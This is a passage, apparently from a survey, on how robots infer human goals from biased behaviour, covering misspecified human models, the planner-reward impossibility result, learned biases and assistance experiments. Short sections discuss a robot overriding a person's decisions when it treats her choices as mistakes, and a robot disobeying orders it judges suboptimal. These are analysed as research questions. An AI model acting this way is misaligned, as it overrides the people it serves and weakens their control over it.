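The assumption can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so an action can become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again.

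For a person with a wrong discount factor or false beliefs about transitions, the paper shows that the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants can be large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound on the divergence is about 3.6 nats. The divergence for a model that always predicted 50:50 would never exceed 0.69 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful in this case.

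### What happened in the experiments

The experiments gave better results than these constants suggest. In three simulated grids of eight by four squares, a person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Her moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues made her either underestimate how often this happened or give too little weight to later rewards. The robot assumed that she was noisily optimal and had to infer the value of the goal, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4.

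In both cases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value. The divergence predicted this error better than the size of her mistaken belief did. In one grid, the same mistake about stray moves changed her behaviour more than in the others, and the robot's error grew faster there.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, with the landing pad's position as the unknown θ. The simulated players either misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game. The robot received 10,000 observations at a time, and the researchers repeated each test with ten separate samples. Smaller errors in the human model again coincided with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

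For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the robot a series of human models, ranging from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the robot inferred the position of the pad.

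This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each task. The models in the last test also improved by moving directly towards the policy that represented the real players. A designer who adds a plausible bias to a model doesn't know whether that bias moves it in that direction.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, for assuming that a single θ fits best, and for leaving log-concavity largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged the first two limitations. They chose parameter distance because the robot might use the reward in an unknown environment, where even a small disagreement could have large effects.

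The two measures can rank errors in opposite orders. If a person prefers fruit by 0.01 and the robot infers that she prefers cake by 0.01, the squared parameter error is only 0.0004, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the maximum. The robot will choose the wrong snack every time, though each mistake leaves her only 0.01 worse off. If she prefers fruit by 1 and the robot infers that she prefers it by 2, the squared error is 1 but the distance is 0, because the robot always chooses correctly.

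The results are also compatible because they cover different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate's strongest negative results allow any reward function, including the strange ones that shaping creates. Hong and colleagues bound the size of the rewards and assume that only one fits best. Improving the human model can therefore steadily reduce the error in a task with a few well-chosen parameters, even though no accuracy short of perfection gives a guarantee for every possible reward.

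*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both lines of work as reasons to learn the human model from data. It summarises Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong model almost always produces an incorrect reward. This summary is too strong if the robot only needs the best policy, because inference with the Boltzmann model still finds that policy for any person who chooses the best actions most often.

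### What carries over to a robot that acts

All these theorems concern a robot that watches without affecting what the person does. The counterexamples still apply to CIRL, because a CIRL game can begin with a phase in which the robot only watches. The guarantees don't automatically apply once the robot acts.

One reason is that the robot's behaviour is part of the person's environment. The outcome of her action depends on the robot's response, so a robot that is wrong about the response she expects is in effect using the wrong transition function. That is one of the errors for which Skalse and Abate found no tolerance. And if the robot changes its policy after learning from her, it may be using the inferred reward in a new environment, where ambiguity in the reward that was harmless before can matter.

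The robot's actions also affect how wrong its model is on average. If the snack robot puts fruit rather than cake at eye level, the divergence at her true preference falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Hong and colleagues' bound then guarantees that the robot learns her favourite. It gives no such guarantee when cake is at eye level. A designer who measured the model's accuracy under one arrangement could not rely on that measurement under the other. A robot with the wrong belief may also choose the worse arrangement.

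The person may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to account for human errors assume a fixed policy, and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning. Hong and colleagues' simulated learners don't cover this case, because each had stopped at a fixed stage of training.

Acting can also help the robot. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and others reduced the ambiguity in rewards by combining observations from several environments, and a CIRL robot may be able to create such environments itself. If it dried the slippery floor and watched which way the person went, it could tell the two reward functions apart, provided she knew the floor was dry.

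## Can the robot learn the human model and the goal together?

A designer could add shelf height to the snack robot's human model and have the robot estimate its effect while learning what the human wants. Steinhardt and Evans did something similar for the procrastinator, with a model that allowed for one particular bias. But behaviour depends on both a person's goal and how she pursues it, and the robot observes only the behaviour. To separate the two, it needs an assumption that it cannot confirm by watching her.

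### Two percentages and three unknowns

The human takes cake 60 per cent of the time when cake is at eye level and 10 per cent of the time when fruit is there. In log-odds of taking cake, these are 0.405 and −2.197. Suppose she prefers fruit by f, and being at eye level gives either snack the same push, p. Then

p − f = 0.405 (cake at eye level)

−p − f = −2.197 (fruit at eye level)

The solution is f = 0.90 and p = 1.30, so the robot correctly concludes that she wants fruit.

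That answer depends on the two pushes being equal. If they can differ, the percentages determine only their sum, 2.60, and her preference for fruit is the push towards cake minus 0.405. She prefers fruit by 2.20 if only cake gains from being at eye level, and cake by 0.41 if only fruit does. Fruit alone could gain if a bowl of fruit in front of her makes her feel guilty about cake, while cake in front of her has no such effect. The robot's conclusion changes from fruit to cake when the push towards cake is less than about 16 per cent of the total.

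Watching her another thousand times would make the two percentages more precise, but the robot would still have only two equations for three unknowns. It could instead put both snacks at the same height. She would then take cake 29 per cent of the time if the pushes are equal, and 60 per cent of the time if only fruit gains from eye level. This test assumes that neither snack gets a push when both are at the same height. If the smell of cake tempts her at any height, no arrangement of the shelf can separate that temptation from her taste for cake.

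### Any goal can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how general the problem is. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation, so the planner contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. They assume that the robot already knows her policy and only has to split it into p and R.

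For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output her policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann give three such "degenerate" pairs:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else;
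- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

Every sensible pair of planner and reward also has a reversed version that produces the same behavior, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. For example, a chess player who keeps winning may want to win, or may want to lose but always choose moves that work against that goal.

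A robot that can't narrow down the reward also can't limit the harm it might do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the robot must serve fruit or cake, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Always serving fruit could leave the human 2 worse off than serving cake. Tossing a coin lowers the largest expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better.

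When the robot must learn both how the human plans and what her reward is, observing her in more environments does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce her behaviour in every environment. More environments can help when the robot already knows how she plans and only the reward is ambiguous.

### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would rescue the robot. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argued as follows:

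1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward can output her behaviour with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits is much simpler than her behaviour.
2. A program that outputs her behaviour can output a degenerate pair with a few more instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so a reasonable pair and its reversed twin are about equally complex.
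4. A pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The programming language matters because a contrived one could make the reasonable pair very short. In any ordinary language, the steps about degenerate and reversed pairs are hard to dispute, but the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that such a pair must specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. Despite a long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving goals from behaviour.

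These points show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by feeding her actual goal into her actual way of planning. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. A similar argument would cast doubt on the preference for simple laws in physics, since the history of the universe fits an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happened. Yet that preference seems to work well for physicists.

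The best argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair contains information about which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is for her. In the degenerate pairs, this information is trivial, because either all of her actions are mistakes or none are. If there is no short way to work out her mistakes from her behaviour, the reasonable pair needs a longer program than the degenerate pairs do. Nobody has proved this either way.

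The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the reasonable pair of human model and goal is the simplest, and reversing both adds three bits to the program. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so the robot considers the right goal eight times as likely as its opposite. The odds stay at 8 to 1 however much the robot observes, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

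Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a penalty for running time would not exclude the degenerate pairs, since they can run about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow mixtures, such as a planner that ignores the reward in some situations and takes the highest immediate reward in others.

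### What modest assumptions rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add normative assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The designer cannot derive them from observed behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that statements about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

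In the snack example, each of these accounts predicts 60 per cent and 10 per cent exactly:

| Account of her behaviour | Her preference | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Eye level gives both snacks an equal push | Fruit by 0.90 | None of those below |
| Only fruit gets a push | Cake by 0.41 | The pushes are equal |
| Cake gets a push of 0.41 and fruit 2.20 | None | The pushes are equal |
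| No push, but she values whatever is at eye level | Cake by 0.41 or fruit by 2.20, depending on the shelf | She doesn't care where a snack stands |
| Equal pushes, but β is −1 | Cake by 0.90 | She tends to choose what she wants |

Few people would object to assuming that she tends to choose what she wants and doesn't care where it is placed. Those two assumptions exclude the strange accounts, including the reversed one. But she might still prefer cake and feel guilty when fruit is at eye level. Only the assumption that the pushes are equal excludes that account, and a designer could reasonably doubt it.

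Even with equal pushes, the robot has to interpret the variation in her choices. When the snacks are level, she takes cake 29 per cent of the time. On the usual reading of the Boltzmann model, those choices are mistakes. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices often assume instead that the person is responding to something the economists can't see, such as how hungry she is that day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that perfectly rational choices then look random to an outsider, and that for a suitable distribution of hidden influences, the formula is the same as in the Boltzmann model.

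Her choices between the two snacks fit both interpretations equally well, but the robot's best action depends on which one is true. If she takes cake by mistake, the robot should always serve fruit, which is worth 0.26 more per day than letting her choose. If she has reasons that only she can see, letting her choose is worth 0.34 more per day than always serving fruit.

Evidence about the person's internal reasoning might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house who can lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could read her reasoning might tell which goal she has, provided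 they knew what each part of it stood for.

### Learning a bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner with as few assumptions as possible. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A robot that models her mistakes only as random noise can't infer whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

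They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not exclude the reversed twin, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The robot knows the person's reward in some tasks. It learns her planner from those and then uses it to infer her reward in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The robot first trains its planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit her behaviour.

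The planner was a neural network designed to plan approximately. The demonstrators were simulated agents moving through 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal and five had biases. Two of the biased agents gave extra weight to immediate rewards; one didn't anticipate that it would do the same later, while the other planned around this. A third looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each of the six agents also had a noisy version.

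Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by planning optimally for the reward it had inferred. These are the averages, in per cent:

| How the robot models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes she is Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns her planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
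| Learns her planner, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns her planner, with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model. Knowing some rewards helped most with the noisy agents that overvalued immediate rewards. With these agents, the robot earned about 99 per cent when it knew some rewards, compared with about 76 per cent when it only started by assuming the agent was optimal.

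The robot that used neither extra assumption shows that the impossibility result matters in practice. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves in new mazes, more than any other method, but earned only 3 per cent of the reward. It earned the same amount for all twelve demonstrators, as one would expect of a planner that had learned to ignore the reward. Again, a robot predicted a person's behaviour well without correctly inferring her goal, and this time it failed to infer the goal at all.

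Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about their gains. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planner, the robot earned 98 per cent with the optimal agent, compared with 87 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. They concluded that approximate planning lost far more than learning the bias gained. This holds for demonstrators who nearly fit the exact model. With the noisy versions, the exact planner averaged only 48 per cent, so a designer who doesn't know how noisy people are has more reason to learn the planner. The experiments involved no real people, and each used 8,000 demonstrations with the same bias in every maze.

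### Recent attempts

*Supervised Reward Inference* leaves out the planner and trains a network to map behaviour directly to a reward, using examples where the reward is known. Under standard assumptions, this approaches the best possible inference with enough data, however irrational the behaviour is. The paper reports near-ceiling results on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The method still requires that somebody know the true rewards in the training examples and that new behaviour come from the same distribution. Researchers can set the rewards in a game, but people may pursue points differently from how they pursue a career.

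Other work lets the assumed rationality vary. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot has a separate rationality parameter for each feature of the task, since a demonstrator may attend to some features and neglect others. After the robot asks the demonstrator to attend to a neglected feature, it uses a second set of parameters for her new demonstrations but assumes that her reward has not changed. This is a sensible way to model a request that changes behaviour, but if the request changed what she wanted, the robot would have to attribute the resulting change in her demonstrations to attention.

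*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to methods that set one β for a whole scenario, because they discount every answer, including those that avoided the bias. If people tend to favour longer texts, someone who picks the shorter of two has probably judged the content, so her answer deserves more weight than the opposite choice would. To apply this, the designer must already know that favouring length is a bias and not a preference.

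### Does interaction supply what is missing?

A CIRL robot can rearrange the shelf, offer a hint or ask a question, which lets it see behaviour that a passive observer would not. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that these interventions can make a difference. They study a person who learns by trial and error which of several options works best, while an observer sees only what she picks.

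Suppose someone's recipe succeeds half the time, but she remembers 40 per cent of its failures as successes. To her, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose recipe really does succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the same distortion applies to every option, no number of observed choices can distinguish the two people. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than guessing.

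Intervention helps if the bias depends on what the person believes, as confirmation bias does. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives it up, while someone who explains away unexpected failures keeps choosing it. In simulation, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 too disruptive for real users and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test also fails for some fixed biases. Someone who forgets some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success responds to forced failures exactly as an unbiased person would.

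A CIRL robot sees the state of the world, so it might notice the failed dishes and realise that she returns to the recipe more often than its results justify. It would still have to decide whether she misremembers the failures or doesn't mind them.

Interaction helps the robot choose between human models that the designer has already thought of, but the robot still needs a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume in their proof that the robot knows what the human would do in every situation, and they let her actions depend on everything that has happened so far. Her policy therefore includes her answers to questions and her reactions to a new shelf, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce these too.

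CIRL gets its normative assumption from the definition of the game, in which the human knows θ, and from the usual solution, in which she plays well. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that real people neither know θ nor play well. One commenter considers this a minor failing, because an AI can't reasonably be expected to work out what someone wants if she can't do so herself. That reply is fair when she has no settled goal, but the person who wants fruit has one, and a friend who knew about the shelf would probably work it out.

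How the robot splits behaviour into goals and mistakes also affects how much control it leaves the human. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a human's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves that reward badly. By this definition, a robot that leaves her imperfect can also be overriding her reward function. If the robot decides that she pursues her goal poorly, it can expect to gain by taking over her decisions, even when what it treats as a mistake is something she wanted.

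Asking her which snack she prefers may not reveal what she wants. If she says "fruit", a robot that assumes people usually say what they want will count this as evidence that she prefers fruit. But someone who prefers cake and feels guilty about it might give the same answer. The robot would need to know whether guilt affects what she says as well as what she takes. It would also need to know whether she would want it to act on her guilt or on her taste for cake.

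## Which human models keep the inference on the intended goal?

No human model can guarantee that the robot infers the right goal from behaviour alone, so the designer has to decide which errors to guard against. The model can include a known human bias or allow for repeated mistakes. The robot can also detect when none of its candidate goals fits the behaviour, or learn from recordings of people.

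### Writing the bias into the model

A person who wants to eat at a vegetarian café may still stop at a doughnut shop on the way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes this kind of temptation in its human model by using hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after d steps counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. The constant k sets how impatient the person is.

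If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so she would rather take $100 now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and changes her mind when day 30 arrives. A "naive" person doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a "sophisticated" person does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doughnuts are worth 10 when she gets them and −9 one step later, for a total of 1. The café is worth 1 at first and 6 one step later, for a total of 7, so it is the better choice overall. The doughnut shop is three steps away. The café is five steps away by the route past the shop, or seven by a route that avoids it.

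| Option | Value from the start | Value one step before the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Café, direct route | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Café, long route | 0.79 | – |

A naive person sets off for the café by the direct route and gives in when she gets near the shop. A sophisticated person knows she would give in, so she takes the long route.

The robot uses the person's path to update a probability for each combination of values, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of person. In one example, it sees someone end up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

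A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, although it rises if the robot initially assigns a lower probability to high noise. The evidence about people is also indirect. In an experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the diner preferred the café rated explanations for paths like these. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. The model and the participants therefore explained the paths in similar ways, but the diner was imaginary, so the experiment couldn't test whether the model recovers a real person's preferences.

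Several explanations can still fit the same path. Someone who takes the long route may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. Adding hyperbolic discounting doesn't help the snack robot, because its model leaves out shelf height.

### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, described a range of biases as changes to the Bellman update that a perfectly rational person would use to plan:

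V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · (r + γ · V(s′)).

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with a Boltzmann-weighted average | She makes random mistakes |
| Transition probabilities T | Raise them to the power n and rescale | She over- or underestimates her control over events |
| Transition probabilities T | Multiply them by exp(ω · (r + γV)) and rescale | She is optimistic (ω above 0) or pessimistic (below 0) |
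| Reward r | Use log(1 + r) for gains and −c · log(1 + \|r\|) for losses | She weighs gains and losses differently |
| Sum of r and γV | Replace it with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | She cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it | She is short-sighted |

Simulations then tested each bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. The robot knew the type and strength of the simulated person's bias. Every type of bias except the altered view of gains and losses had some setting at which the robot inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person.

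With 30 observed steps, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) was the most informative setting. The second most informative was underestimating one's control over events (n = 0.1), which would lead a person to treat a 90 per cent chance as about 55 per cent.

A human's bias can help a robot infer her preferences. For example, a driver who plans well ahead makes the same moves whether or not she likes going fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't care about speed stays in her lane. A robot that correctly models the driver as short-sighted can therefore infer from her moves whether she likes speed.

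The comparison used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse. So it shows that a bias can make a person's behaviour more informative, but not that people's actual biases usually do.

The robot also needs the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had it treat a biased person as merely noisy, its inference could be worse than its initial belief. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

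That finding is more encouraging for designers than Skalse and Abate's worst-case result on wrong discount factors. Only three states in the random environments had any reward, which excludes most of the strange reward functions that the worst-case result relies on.

### A person who is still learning

People also behave differently while they are learning what their actions do or what they enjoy, as when someone tries a new kind of music. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models a person who estimates the value of each action from experience. Her estimates start at zero, and she chooses among actions with the Boltzmann formula.

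For each possible goal, the robot works out how rewarding the human's experiences so far would have been. It uses this to calculate what she would now think of each action, and therefore how likely her next choice is.

Their simplest example has two actions, A and B, which we can think of as buttons. Button A normally gives an apple and button B a banana, but each gives the other fruit with probability ε. The person doesn't know which button normally gives which fruit. Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 3, and she judges a button by its last result.

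She presses A at random and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she presses A again 95 per cent of the time, but if she likes bananas, she does so only 5 per cent of the time. Her second choice reveals her preference even if ε is 1/2 and the buttons make no difference to which fruit she gets. An expert would know this and choose at random, so her choices would reveal nothing. When ε is small, the expert's choices reveal more than the learner's because both of them depend on her preference.

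In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, the robot initially gave each one a probability of 4 per cent. If it mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, it still gave the true function barely more than 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations.

The robot did better if it modelled her as learning, even if it was wrong about how she learned. The parameter λ sets how much she relies on the full outcome of an attempt rather than on her estimate for the next step. When the true λ was 0.5, the robot gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed λ up to 0.8. That is five times the initial probability, though still far from certainty.

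If demonstrators can practise first, the designer may not need to model learning. In Giles and Chan's simulations, the error from treating a learner as an expert shrank as her behaviour settled. However, practice doesn't help with a permanent habit, and they did not test real people.

### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose someone takes the same slow route to work every day, although the robot knows she wants to arrive quickly. The Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as an independent random error, so after four days on the slow route, it still predicts that she will take the fast one on the fifth.

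Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, changed what the person chooses at random. Instead of making a separate noisy choice each time, she picks a whole policy and sticks to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. The designer also chooses a base distribution, which sets how consistent people's policies tend to be. As the robot observes her actions, it updates its belief about her policy, so it comes to expect the slow route.

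Laidlaw and Dragan assume the robot knows the reward and leave inferring goals to future work, but we can apply their formula to the snack robot. Suppose she has a fixed probability q of taking cake when it is at eye level, β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the snack she wants is worth 1 a day. Then J is 10q if she wants cake and 10(1 − q) if she wants fruit.

After many days, the robot knows that q is 0.6. If it started undecided and its base distribution treats the snacks alike, the odds that she wants cake approach e⁶/e⁴, or about 7.4 to 1. Watching her choose from the same shelf for more days can't take the odds beyond that limit. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, the odds reached 22,000 to 1 after 50 choices and kept growing.

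The robot still favours the wrong snack, but its belief levels off at 88 per cent, so it still has a reason to ask. At that level, placing the large cake order from the off-switch example without asking has an expected value of −0.31.

This protection weakens if one bias affects many choices. Suppose she wants healthy food, but on each of three shelves the sweet option at eye level tempts her 60 per cent of the time. The model treats these as three independent habits, so its odds that she wants sweet food approach about 400 to 1.

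The experiments tested prediction and teamwork. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, the Boltzmann model predicted real people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recorded players, without using any recordings itself. It adapted to each person during a game of about three minutes.

Some of the policy distribution's success came from predicting that people would stand still, which they did most of the time. Even a version with no information about the reward seemed to do well until Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the moments when people stood still. With those moments excluded, the policy distribution still beat the Boltzmann model but was slightly less accurate than imitation.

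Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robots to play with each kind of modelled human, then paired these robots with a simulated partner that imitated real players. Robots trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than robots trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving them a memory, so that they could adapt to the partner's habits, made little difference. The gain may therefore have come from training with more varied partners, although Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with a memory may be harder to train.

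### Noticing that no goal fits

A designer can't list every bias or everything a person might care about. Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the robot's list, so one of them can receive most of the probability even if they all explain the person's behaviour badly.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot also estimate how well the goals it is considering can explain what the person did. The robot uses this estimate, called "situational confidence", to decide how much to learn from the person's behavior. The paper demonstrates the method on a robot arm that learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it.

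We can get a similar effect by letting the robot fit β to each push. Suppose that an arm is carrying a cup, and the robot thinks the person wants it either close to the table or far from a laptop. She actually wants to prevent a spill, so she tilts the cup upright. The robot scores the pushes she could have given as follows:

| Push | Score if she wants the cup low | Score if she wants it far from the laptop |
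|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 | 1 |
| Tilt | 0.3 | 0 |

If β is fixed at 3, the tilt raises the robot's belief that she wants the cup low from 0.5 to 0.70, only because tilting the cup also lowers it a little. If the robot fits β, the best-fitting value is 0 under both goals, because the tilt scores below average under each. The tilt then has probability 1/3 under both goals, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5.

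The robot risks ignoring a real correction. Here it avoids learning the wrong goal, but it also doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli and others, describes a check for features missing from the reward function. The robot finds the single θ that best explains the human's orders so far. After one order, a robot acting on that θ should nearly always obey. If it would disobey the human's first order, its features probably leave out something she cares about, so it should defer to her more.

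Suppose a person can order a snack with 5, 10 or 15 grams of sugar, and the robot assumes she wants either as much sugar as possible or as little as possible. She orders the one with 10 grams because it is the only one without nuts. Under either assumption, another snack would suit her better, so the robot would disobey her, and it can tell that its model of her preferences is missing something.

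According to the paper, a robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot with extra, irrelevant features is more obedient, but still does better than one that always obeys. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature matters should therefore usually include it. But each extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order, so it is less likely to notice that a feature is missing.

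### Why these checks miss a proxy that fits

Both checks compare what the robot expected with what the person did, so they can't detect a wrong goal that predicts her behaviour correctly. If the snack without nuts had been the one with 15 grams of sugar, "she likes sugar" would have explained her order. The robot would have obeyed her and then bought other sweet snacks, including some with nuts.

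The snack robot with a fitted β has the same problem, because "wants cake" predicts her choices perfectly whenever cake is at eye level. The best-fitting β is also higher for this proxy than for her intended goal, so a robot that treats a higher β as a sign of a better explanation would be more confident in the proxy.

To find the error, the robot needs a situation in which the proxy predicts the wrong behaviour. If the robot puts fruit at eye level, the proxy still predicts that she will take cake 60 per cent of the time, but she takes cake only 10 per cent of the time. Under the proxy, the probability that she takes cake at most once in ten such days is only about 0.2 per cent.

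But a robot that believes she wants cake keeps cake at eye level, so it can continue to pass its own check. Even if it failed, the robot would learn only that something was wrong, but not that the shelf was the cause.

### Human models learned from recordings

A designer can also train the human model on recordings of people pursuing known goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a building task based on the video game Minecraft. The human, but not the assistant, sees the plan of a house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

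There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for the assistant to hold a separate probability for each. A neural network instead predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible futures and choose its action.

The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They then compared eight human models:

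- two that simply learned to earn as much reward as possible, one of them roughly Boltzmann-rational;
- three that imitated the recordings, using the sessions alone, the sessions with a helper, or both;
- three that combined each imitation model with a search for high reward, a method known as piKL.

The table shows both reward-based models, and the versions of the other two kinds that used all the recordings.

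| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

An error of 1.98 corresponds to giving each recorded action a probability of about 14 per cent, and an error of 12.23 to a probability of about 1 in 200,000. An assistant that relied on the Boltzmann-like model would expect the builder to be very efficient, so it could treat an ordinary detour as strong evidence about the house.

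Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. The imitation model predicted single actions slightly better than piKL, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. In Milli and Dragan's example, too, the model that predicted actions best was not the most useful one.

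In simulation, the piKL builder needed 245 actions to build the house alone and 179 with the chosen assistant, which built 26 per cent of it. An assistant trained to imitate the human helper saved only about four actions.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated the piKL-trained assistant 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it would remove similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

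This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a realistic human model can help real people with a complex goal. It doesn't show that piKL works better with people than a Boltzmann model does, because the study didn't include an assistant trained with a Boltzmann model, and the comparison between the two models used only simulated builders.

The researchers also chose the goals, so they knew what each person was trying to build and gave the human model this information, which behaviour alone can't supply. Nobody has a similar description of what a person wants from her career or her friendships. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to act as a person with a given task. The assistant could then learn to misread people wherever the language model imitates them badly.

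### An assistant that sees its reward

In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees its reward and doesn't have to infer the goal. It keeps a separate record of rewards for each human action, and needs only the list of actions it can take and the reward it received.

The guarantee on the pair's reward assumes that in each round the human looks back at all her past preferences, calculates the pair of policies that a planner controlling both players would choose, and plays her half. It also assumes that she doesn't react to what the assistant does, and that she changes her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. People who get annoyed by a mistake and try something else violate these assumptions.

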